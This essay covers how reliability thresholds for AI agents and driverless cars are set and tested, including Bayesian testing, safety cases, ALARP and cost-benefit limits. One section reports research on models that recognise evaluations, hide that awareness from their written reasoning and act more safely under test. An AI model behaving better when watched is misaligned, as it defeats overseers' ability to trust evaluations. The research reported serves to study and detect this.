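The software may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but engineers knew this from years of operating many copies. Other writers have credited the pair with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can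 pay for.

### Evidence that can replace some of the testing

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without overstating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people could justify such detailed beliefs, yet the result depends heavily on them when a test produces no failures.

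Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require much less. In their main example, the assessor states only a probability θ that the system already meets a strict engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no failure rate could realistically fall. The method considers every set of beliefs that fits these statements and uses the one least favourable to the system. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is within the limit *p* is at least

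$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million, which is more than the RAND figure. The same formula applies to the refund agent. If the retailer starts out 90% sure that serious failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, it needs about 755 chats without one to be 95% sure that the rate is within the 1 in 1,000 limit. If it starts out 10% sure, it needs about 5,200.

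The reduction in testing depends on whether the assessor can justify the initial 90%. A good record with earlier products might help. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, a developer whose last nine systems all met their targets could claim a 10 in 11 chance that the next one will too, if it closely resembles the others. A single failure in the new test can also eliminate the reduction. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, where the fleet has one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Confident starting points call for caution in general, because expensive analyses that predict very rare accidents are often wrong, as Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

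The system's design is a better source of confidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that block dangerous actions. The retailer's payment lock, for example, is a small piece of ordinary code that engineers can read and test thoroughly, so the claim that nobody gets a refund without an identity check doesn't depend on the language model. This is harder for a car, because a guard that prevents collisions has to recognise other vehicles, which probably requires AI.

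Redundancy, where several separately written programs vote on each answer, is less convincing because the programs may make the same mistakes. Using one agent to check another has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 such versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and errors coincided far more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Several versions are still better than one, but checking for rare joint failures takes as much testing as before.

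A formal proof can show mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. The retailer might prove that its payment code never releases more than $500 without approval. It couldn't prove that the agent judges damaged goods correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "damaged". Proofs can also contain mistakes or rest on a wrong description of the real world. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the tools had improved but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

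### Running thousands of tests at once

Software agents don't have to be tested in real time. If a simulated chat takes five minutes and the retailer runs 1,000 at once, it can finish 30,000 in two and a half hours. Butler and Finelli allowed for cases like this, calculating that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aviation limit if each test took a tenth of a second.

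A retailer that tests an AI system on 30,000 chats still needs a way to decide whether each answer is right. At two minutes per chat, checking them by hand takes 1,000 hours. An automatic checker is faster, but if it misses one serious failure in five, the retailer needs 25% more chats to support the same reliability claim. If it misses one kind of failure every time, extra chats won't reveal that failure.

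The simulated customers may also differ from real ones. Suppose 2% of real customers dispute the refund amount, and the agent makes a serious mistake with a tenth of them. These customers alone would cause two serious failures per 1,000 requests, twice the limit, but a test without disputes would miss all of them. Pan and colleagues report that even the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty levels and the judge. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that buyers need to know the chance that a system will get through a series of future uses without failure, which is harder to estimate than a failure rate on past tests.

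The retailer can reduce this problem by drawing test cases from real requests, if its records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real hazard. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A retailer that logs both wrong payments and slow refunds as "errors" could have the same problem.

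Correlated failures also weaken the evidence. Suppose the retailer reaches 30,000 chats by running 300 requests 100 times each. If the agent always gets a given request right or always gets it wrong, the retailer has only 300 independent trials. If none fail, they support a failure rate below 1%, whereas 30,000 independent trials would support one below 0.01%. This is the worst case, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved most tasks either on every run or on none, so 300 different requests provide much more evidence than 300 repeats of one.

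Failures also cluster in real use. Pan and colleagues found that the monthly counts of Waymo's test cars dropping out of autonomous mode varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once they allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement from no change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure immediately follows another.

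### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that looked inside a model for signs that it had detected a test. Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

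Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the effect as a behaviour's rate in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model acts deceptively in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit is 10%. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the model acts deceptively 25% of the time in ordinary use, so it passes the test but exceeds the limit.

A larger test reduces the error due to chance, but if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, every extra run has the same bias. Combining test-like and realistic conditions in one average can hide the difference between them. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test and never in real use, while the other behaves well half the time everywhere, yet both average 50%. The tester therefore has to score each condition separately and compare the results.

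If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is clearly able to do it. A low failure rate is useful if the test was harder on the model than real use would be. Claims that a model rarely does something it has a reason to hide are the most doubtful.

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it recognizes that it is being tested, but this can miss many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

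Donnelly and colleagues then looked for a better way to detect when a model recognises a test. They trained a model to add a "§" sign to its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning, so that they would know which prompts it had recognised. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

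It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the hazardous episodes where it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could both make the model suspect a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

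The retailer can check the simulation by comparing the agent's failure rate in it with the rate in the real chats that staff review each week. A much higher rate in real chats would mean the simulation was a poor guide to real performance, whether or not the agent had recognised that it was in a simulation.

### Updates

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software as the claim. Discarding all the old evidence after every small update seems excessive, so Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version of a car drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The extra miles depend on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

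| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version met its engineering goal, but is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Updates are most disruptive when a reliability claim relies on evidence from real use. At 10,000 requests a month, the retailer needs three months of real requests to support a 99.99% claim. If the vendor changes the model every month and the count restarts each time, the retailer will never collect enough. It could instead repeat a simulated test overnight after each update, or require the vendor to keep the old version available.

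### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects the test results to the claim and sets out the assumptions in between. For the refund agent, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay before an identity check | Inspection and tests of the payment lock | Another route to the payment system |
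| Other serious failures affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | 2,995 varied chats without a serious failure | A checker that misses wrong amounts |
| The test chats resemble real ones | A random sample of last month's requests | A new product line or a change in customers |
| The results still apply | A record of the model, prompt, policy and tool versions | An update to any of them |

Laying out the argument like this shows where more work would help. If the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its simulated customers are too unlike real ones for the test to count, simulated chats alone can't justify more than 90% confidence, no matter how many it runs. Spending the next week reviewing real requests would help more than running another 30,000 simulations.

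A safety case can still be wrong. The company that writes it usually wants to release the product, and a long document can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Salako and Muhammad note that one recent approach, Assurance 2.0, therefore requires assessors to list the reasons an argument might fail and address each one explicitly.

### When testing delays a release

Testing to the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000 is unlikely to cause much delay. The 2,995 simulated chats take about 15 minutes to run and 100 hours to check by hand, so five people could finish in half a week. Collecting realistic requests and writing the checks will probably take longer.

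For a limit of one in a million, the retailer would need about 3 million chats, which is 25 years of real requests. It could simulate them in about ten days, but it would have to rely on an automatic checker, and at such a low failure rate a small flaw in the simulation could matter more than anything the test measured. Stopping the worst failures with payment limits and locks would be more practical than trying to show by testing that the model never causes them.

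Testing delays a release mainly when the permitted failure rate is very low and the evidence has to come from real use, as with road deaths. Frequent updates lengthen the delay. For most office software with a moderate failure limit, failing the test delays release more than running it does, because the developer then has to find the agent's fault, fix it and test again.

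## How an acceptance threshold is chosen

So far the retailer's limit of one serious failure per 1,000 requests has been a made-up number. To choose a real one, it could adopt a target that some industry already uses, or require the agent to do at least as well as the clerks it replaces. It could also keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far too much, or work out the failure rate at which the agent stops being worth using. These methods can give very different limits for the same agent.

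### A fixed target

Aviation has the best-known fixed targets. Engineers classify each way an aircraft's systems could fail by its worst effect, and regulators allow the worse kinds less often. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, has these limits:

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
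| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

British regulators derived the last figure from accident records, rather than from a judgment about the value of a life, when they certified Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that aircraft had one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so its systems could cause one severe accident per 10 million hours in total. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system together, so they assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours. JAA's *System Design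 and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's aviation authorities, acknowledges that the regulators assumed the 100 "arbitrarily".

With a fixed target, every manufacturer has the same limit years before finishing a design, and a company running late can't negotiate a looser one. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because it considers the safety record of the aircraft built under them acceptable.

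But a target can go out of date. A 2024 post on an engineering mailing list, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, calls the one-in-a-billion target a "legacy number" that might be 10 to 100 times too lenient for today's larger fleets. That is a rough guess, but some arithmetic supports the worry. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, their total is 375 million hours. Over that time, a failure that happens once per billion hours has a 31% chance of happening at least once. Yet the FAA reserves this class for failures that nobody expects in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type.

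The numerical threshold is only part of the rule. The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. With rare exceptions, it also doesn't accept a design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is. The JAA guidance doesn't apply the calculation directly to software, because engineers can't tell how many errors remain in a program after testing. Regulators instead control how developers write and check the software. People who ask for "aviation-grade" failure rates from a language model are therefore using a number that aviation regulators didn't intend for software.

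Factories and railways often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, or rules based on it. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each of which is a range of failure rates for one protective function, such as a valve that shuts off a tank before it bursts. itemis, a software company, lists the ranges for functions that rarely have to act:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
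|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers find the required level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk that is tolerable. Suppose the tank would burst once in 10 years without the valve, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act, which is level 3. This method ties the target to the actual hazard, but someone still has to decide how often a burst is tolerable.

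A level belongs to one function, so the phrase "level 3 AI agent" has no meaning. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, current practice under the standard doesn't let AI carry out safety functions directly, and the standard's methods don't fully cover the kinds of error AI makes. Rules written for AI are still being prepared, and the comment period for one part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed only in April 2026. A retailer could use this method to set a target for its payment lock, but it would need another way to choose a limit for the language model.

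### Doing as well as the clerks

The retailer could instead accept the agent if it fails no more often than the people it replaces. If clerks pay the wrong person or the wrong amount on 0.5% of requests, the agent's error rate has to be 0.5% or lower. RAND used this kind of benchmark to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match the death rate of human drivers. The British regulators originally set the aviation target in the same way, using the record of existing aircraft as their standard.

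This method doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life or a lost refund. It also stops people from comparing the agent with a perfect clerk. A fixed failure limit of 0.1% would rule out an agent that fails on 0.3% of requests and leave customers with clerks who fail on 0.5%.

The retailer first has to find out how often its clerks fail, and it may never have checked their work as closely as it plans to check the agent's. If testers read every line of the agent's chats but count only the clerks' mistakes that customers complained about, the agent will look worse than it is. The retailer also has to decide which clerks to compare the agent with, because a trainee in December probably makes more mistakes than an experienced clerk in March.

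Serious mistakes can also become more common for some customers even when the total falls. Suppose the clerks make 50 serious mistakes in 10,000 requests, spread evenly, and the agent makes 40. But 30 of the agent's mistakes affect the 1,000 customers who write in broken English. The clerks make 5 mistakes with this group, so its risk is six times as high with the agent. The retailer could require the agent to match the clerks for each group separately. The zero-failure formula would then require about 600 chats from each group without a serious failure.

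### As low as reasonably practicable

Once a company has met a fixed limit or matched its clerks, neither method gives it a reason to improve further. British safety law does, by requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the money, time or trouble it would take and the risk. An owner must therefore still take a precaution whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which enforces the law, describes this as a bias on the side of safety.

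HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) combines the ALARP rule with fixed limits. A worker's risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000. Below one in a million, HSE wouldn't usually ask for further reductions. Most real risks are well under the upper limits, so in practice the ALARP rule determines far more decisions than the limits. In construction, for example, a worker's risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000.

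HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each death at about £1.3 million and the injuries at smaller sums, which makes eliminating the risk worth £9,283. It then multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", which it thinks is unlikely to be above 10, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

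HSE has no formula for the factor. It says its nuclear inspectors start, as a rule of thumb, from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The law covers injuries and illness rather than refunds, but the retailer could use the same method. Suppose each serious failure costs $500, and a human could review each of the agent's decisions for $1 and catch nine failures in ten. If the agent fails on 0.1% of requests, the review prevents an average loss of 45 cents per request. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the retailer would drop the review because it costs more than twice what it saves. With a factor of 3, the retailer would have to keep the review until the failure rate dropped below 0.074%, and with a factor of 10, until it dropped below 0.022%.

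ALARP adapts well to new technology. If an automatic check could do the same job for ten cents, it would become compulsory even for much more reliable agents, without anyone having to change a numerical threshold. A company also can't argue that it is too small to afford a precaution, because HSE ignores a company's finances when it applies the test.

The weakness is that two reasonable inspectors could interpret "gross" differently. The paper *ALARP—What does it really mean?* examines an apparent conflict between this test and ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects any safety measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. Money spent on a measure that costs 10 times the value of its benefits might prevent more harm somewhere else.

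For most everyday hazards, employers avoid this calculation by following established good practice. But the IET says AI has no generally agreed norms of good safety practice, and HSE warns that a practice may not be good enough even if everyone in an industry follows it.

ALARP is also a poor measure of the losses caused by delay. Under the HSE checklist, a company counts only its own costs, and it counts postponed production mostly as lost interest on the income. A developer that delayed an agent by four months could count little of its lost revenue and none of the time its customers spent on hold. These rules may be sensible for a guard rail on a factory machine, but the public loses much more when the precaution is to withhold a useful product.

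### The lowest expected cost

The fourth method counts those losses. Let *b* be the benefit of each success, *c* the loss from each failure, and *V₀* the average value per case of the present way of working. If the agent fails on a share *p* of cases, its average value per case is (1 − p)b − pc. Using it pays when this is at least V₀:

$$(1-p)b-pc\ge V_0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\le\frac{b-V_0}{b+c}$$

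Suppose a correct decision is worth $5, a failure costs $500, and the agent costs almost nothing to run. Clerks who fail on 0.5% of requests produce an average of $2.48 per request and cost $1.48 in wages, so V₀ is $1. The limit on the agent's failure rate is then (5 − 1)/(5 + 500), or 0.79%.

That is higher than the clerks' own failure rate. If the retailer gets 10,000 requests a month, an agent that fails on 0.75% of them would make 25 more serious mistakes a month than the clerks. These would cost $12,625, but the retailer would save $14,750 in wages. The retailer would reject this agent under the comparison method and accept it under the cost method.

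The $1 review changes the limit. If it stops 90% of failures, and a stopped failure yields nothing, only a tenth of failures still cost $500:

$$(1-p)\times 5-0.1p\times 500-1\ge 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\le\frac{3}{55}\approx 5.5\%$$

So the retailer could use a much weaker agent if someone checked its work. But an agent that is just good enough to beat the clerks on its own may still do better with a reviewer:

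| Agent's failure rate | Value per request, alone | Value per request, with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4.50 | $3.95 | Agent alone |
| 0.5% | $2.48 | $3.73 | Agent with review |
| 3% | −$10.15 | $2.35 | Agent with review |
| 6% | −$25.30 | $0.70 | Clerks, at $1 |

The review saves more than it costs whenever the failure rate is above 0.22%, so that is the right threshold for removing the reviewer. A threshold of 0.79% is right only if the retailer has to choose between an unsupervised agent and the clerks. People who argue about whether an AI system is reliable enough often leave out what they are comparing it with, and here the choice of comparison changes the threshold more than threefold.

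The main advantage of this method is that everyone can see its inputs and dispute them. Someone who thinks the limit is too lenient has to say which number is wrong. The assumption that the reviewer catches 90% of failures is an obvious candidate, because a person who sees one bad refund in 200 may stop looking carefully. If the reviewer catches only half of the failures, the limit with review drops from 5.5% to 1.2%. Researchers have weighed two kinds of error in the same way to study how much evidence a regulator should require before approving a drug.

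The method's simplicity also causes its disadvantages. It requires a price for every kind of harm, and it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. It also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to frequent small losses with the same average.

### Whether to wait for a better version

The cost rule compares the current agent with the clerks. But the retailer could also wait for a better version, which the developer may be working on.

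Suppose the better version arrives after *N* more requests, whatever the retailer does now. If the present agent has an average value of V₁ per request, releasing it now gains

$$N(V_1-V_0)$$

compared with waiting. The better version doesn't appear in the formula because the retailer gets it either way. If the present agent already beats the clerks, waiting only loses value, however good the next version will be.

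For example, an agent that fails on 0.5% of requests is worth $3.73 per request with a review, compared with $1 for the clerks. Suppose a version that fails on 0.1% is four months away. At 10,000 requests a month, waiting for it instead of deploying the current agent would cost the retailer about $109,000, and the retailer would have the new version after four months either way.

The argument assumes that an early release doesn't reduce the value of the later version, but it could if customers lose trust. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a widely shared mistake by the first version makes customers refuse to deal with any agent for a year after the better one is ready. The better version, working alone, would have been worth $3.50 more per request than the clerks, or about $419,000 over that year. A one in three chance of losing this costs about $140,000 on average, which is more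 than the $109,000 the retailer gains by releasing early. The retailer should then wait, provided the better version wouldn't cause a similar reaction. The two options break even at a 26% chance of such a reaction.

Irreversible harm is a less straightforward reason to wait. If an agent leaks customers' bank details, no upgrade can make them secret again. Strictly, this loss belongs in *c*, so an agent with a large enough risk of it doesn't beat the clerks. But a retailer judging the agent by monthly results could easily miss harm that shows up years later. HSE therefore calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially when the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise accept some learning by doing with new technologies, but not where the risks are irreversible or threaten humanity's existence.

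Uncertainty about the failure rate can also justify waiting, but often a safeguard works just as well. Suppose the retailer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent fails on 0.5% of requests and a 20% chance that it fails on 3%. The expected failure rate is 1%, above the 0.79% limit, so the retailer shouldn't let the agent work alone, even though it is probably better than the clerks. But with a review, the agent does better than the clerks at either failure rate. The retailer can start using it immediately and learn the failure rate from the reviewer's records.

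RAND has modelled the same choice for driverless cars, where an early release can cost lives and so can a late one.

### Who bears the risk

A retailer doing this calculation for itself may leave out other people's losses. Suppose a wrong refund costs a customer $500, but only one customer in ten notices and gets the money back from the retailer. The retailer's average loss is then $50, and its own limit is 4/55, or 7.3%. That is about nine times what the limit would be if the retailer counted everybody's losses.

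Liability can close this gap. If the law made the retailer compensate every customer, its calculation would again include the full $500, and the limit would drop back to 0.79%. The ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot made the airline compensate one passenger. But liability works only if people discover the mistake and can prove it.

HSE partly addresses the problem by setting separate limits for workers and the public. The public's upper limit is ten times as strict and applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the wider benefit of society, whereas workers earn a living from the dangerous job. HSE also requires employers who move a risk to someone else to subtract that added risk from the benefit to their staff. For example, an employer who installs a fan to blow fumes out of a workshop must count the added risk to the neighbours.

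The same subtraction would be useful for AI. If a faster agent saves most customers ten minutes but makes more mistakes with those who write in broken English, the retailer should subtract the harm from those mistakes from the value of the time saved. It could also use some of its savings to compensate the customers it harms. This would answer much of the objection that some people bear the risk while others get the benefit, as long as money can make up for the harm.

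### Why people ask more of machines than of people

Surveys about driverless cars suggest that many people wouldn't accept a machine only slightly better than a human. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people about the traffic risks they would accept. They estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's. If the retailer required its agent to be five times as reliable as its clerks, it would arrive at the limit of 1 in 1,000.

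In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) trace these demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Most people can't be much better than average, but some are. A driver with half the average crash rate would double their risk by switching to a car that is only as safe as the average driver, so it is reasonable for them to ask for one at least twice as safe as the average driver.

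Other reasons for the demand don't depend on a mistake. A fault in an agent can affect every customer on the same day, while one clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's customers. People may also doubt the company's figures, and asking for a fivefold improvement leaves room for the true figure to be worse than advertised.

The reliability people demand also seems to depend on the stakes. Most people in the poll that Tangermann reports were open to a customer-service system that works nine times in ten, but they would be unlikely to accept a car that completed only nine journeys in ten. People may demand less as they gain experience with such products.

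Regulators give public feeling more weight than pure cost-benefit reasoning would. HSE says its attempt to define "tolerable" risk goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which concluded in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that look after young people.

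Public opinion is good evidence of what people value, such as protection for children or fairness between customers, but much weaker evidence of how often a machine fails. If people demand a fivefold improvement because they overestimate the machine's failure rate, publishing reliable figures would be better than raising the threshold. If they still demand it after seeing the figures, a developer has to take that seriously, because people who distrust the product won't use it. But the developer should also tell them the drawbacks of the stricter threshold, such as slower refunds or, with cars, crashes that a better-than-human driver would have avoided.

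### Rare catastrophes

Suppose that in one failure out of a thousand, fraudsters find a wording that makes the agent pay them $1 million overnight, while the other 999 failures still cost $500 each. The average cost of a failure rises to about $1,500, and the failure-rate limit for an unsupervised agent drops from 0.79% to 0.27%.

An agent that fails on 0.2% of requests would pass. Over 120,000 requests a year, it would leave the retailer about $119,000 better off on average than the clerks would. But the retailer would gain about $359,000 in most years and lose $1 million or more to fraud in about one year in five. A large chain could absorb such a loss, but a small shop might go bankrupt before it could earn the money back.

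The limit also depends on the share of failures that are disasters, which the retailer can't measure. If disasters make up one failure in a hundred, the limit drops to 0.038%. To show by testing that disasters make up less than one in a thousand, the retailer would need to see about 3,000 failures without a disaster among them. At a failure rate of 0.2%, that takes 1.5 million requests, or more than 12 years of business. The chemical plant has the same problem. If its explosion is ten times as likely as the engineers think, the £93,000 it might have to spend becomes £930,000. HSE therefore expects companies to show how their conclusions change when such estimates are wrong, sometimes by a factor of three or more.

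Even with better estimates, the cost method has no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit can justify any danger. HSE rejects this and holds that society finds some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". For a major industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That limit came from a political decision about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE then used that judgment as a guide for similar sites.

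HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. A strict cost-benefit analyst would call this a mistake, since the number of deaths is the same. HSE answers that a large accident does further harm by destroying confidence in the arrangements that protect everyone. This seems a fair reason for some extra weight, though it doesn't show how much weight to add.

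Setting a risk tolerance is harder for AI companies developing advanced models because they have no record of past catastrophes to start from. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that emerging safety practices for these models often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it.

The easiest solution for the refund agent is to cap the size of the disaster. If the payment system stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $20,000, the worst night costs $20,000 instead of $1 million. The average cost of a failure drops to about $520, and the limit for the unsupervised agent rises back to 0.76%. The retailer no longer needs to know exactly how rare the disaster is, because even if one failure in a hundred is a disaster, the limit is still 0.57%.

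## Driverless cars: the cost of waiting and the cost of releasing too early

A retailer can cap its refund agent's losses and repay customers after a mistake, but a company that runs driverless cars can't undo a death. Waiting to release the cars also leads to deaths, because human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016 and a safer car can't save anyone until people can use it. In 2017 two researchers forecast how many people would die because of the wait, and driverless cars have since driven far enough to test parts of that forecast.

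### A forecast of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared forecasts for three policies on selling driverless cars in the United States. One allowed sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

People who use the model supply its assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs: how fast total driving grows, how much safer human-driven cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread, how much extra travel they encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can receive upgrades. In simplified form, the number of deaths in year *t* is

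$$D_t=M_t\left[s_t a_t+(1-s_t)h_t\right]$$

Here *M* is the total miles driven, *s* is the share that driverless cars drive, and *a* and *h* are the death rates per mile for driverless and human-driven cars. The number of lives saved is the total deaths in a future without driverless cars minus this total.

The first driverless cars on sale save very few lives themselves. If 37,000 people die on the roads each year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles would save 185 lives a year, compared with about 26,600 for cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles. So early release is valuable mainly if it brings forward the time when very safe cars do most of the driving. Kalra and Groves thought it would, because people take decades to replace their cars and driverless cars improve as they drive more miles.

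They ran about 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% better than the average human | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

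The cars become very safe at almost the same time in both scenarios. Most of the difference seems to come from the 20-year head start in sales, so early release would probably look better here even if the cars learned little from being on the road.

The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in every scenario in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In many scenarios, the long-term gain was more than half a million lives.

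Kalra and Groves chose the 500 scenarios to explore different assumptions, and they say that their model doesn't predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve. A result that holds in every scenario could still be wrong if the scenarios all share a mistaken assumption.

### Whether early crashes would put people off

The most doubtful assumption is about the speed of adoption. The user sets it as an input, so a notorious crash doesn't slow sales in the model unless the user chooses to include that effect. Both researchers knew this could matter. Kalra said that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", and Groves worried that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years", as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

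Suppose an early crash might turn the public against driverless cars for good, before they had saved anyone. By a rough calculation from the two scenarios in the table, early release would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a backlash was above 47%. A backlash that lasted 20 years would do roughly the same damage as a 20-year wait.

Driverless cars could also be released at some point between 2020 and 2040. Suppose waiting a few years would mean losing 100,000 of the 1.1 million lives but would remove the risk of a permanent backlash. Waiting would be worthwhile if that risk was above 9%. Kalra accepted that the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" cars that are barely better than average and cars that are nearly perfect.

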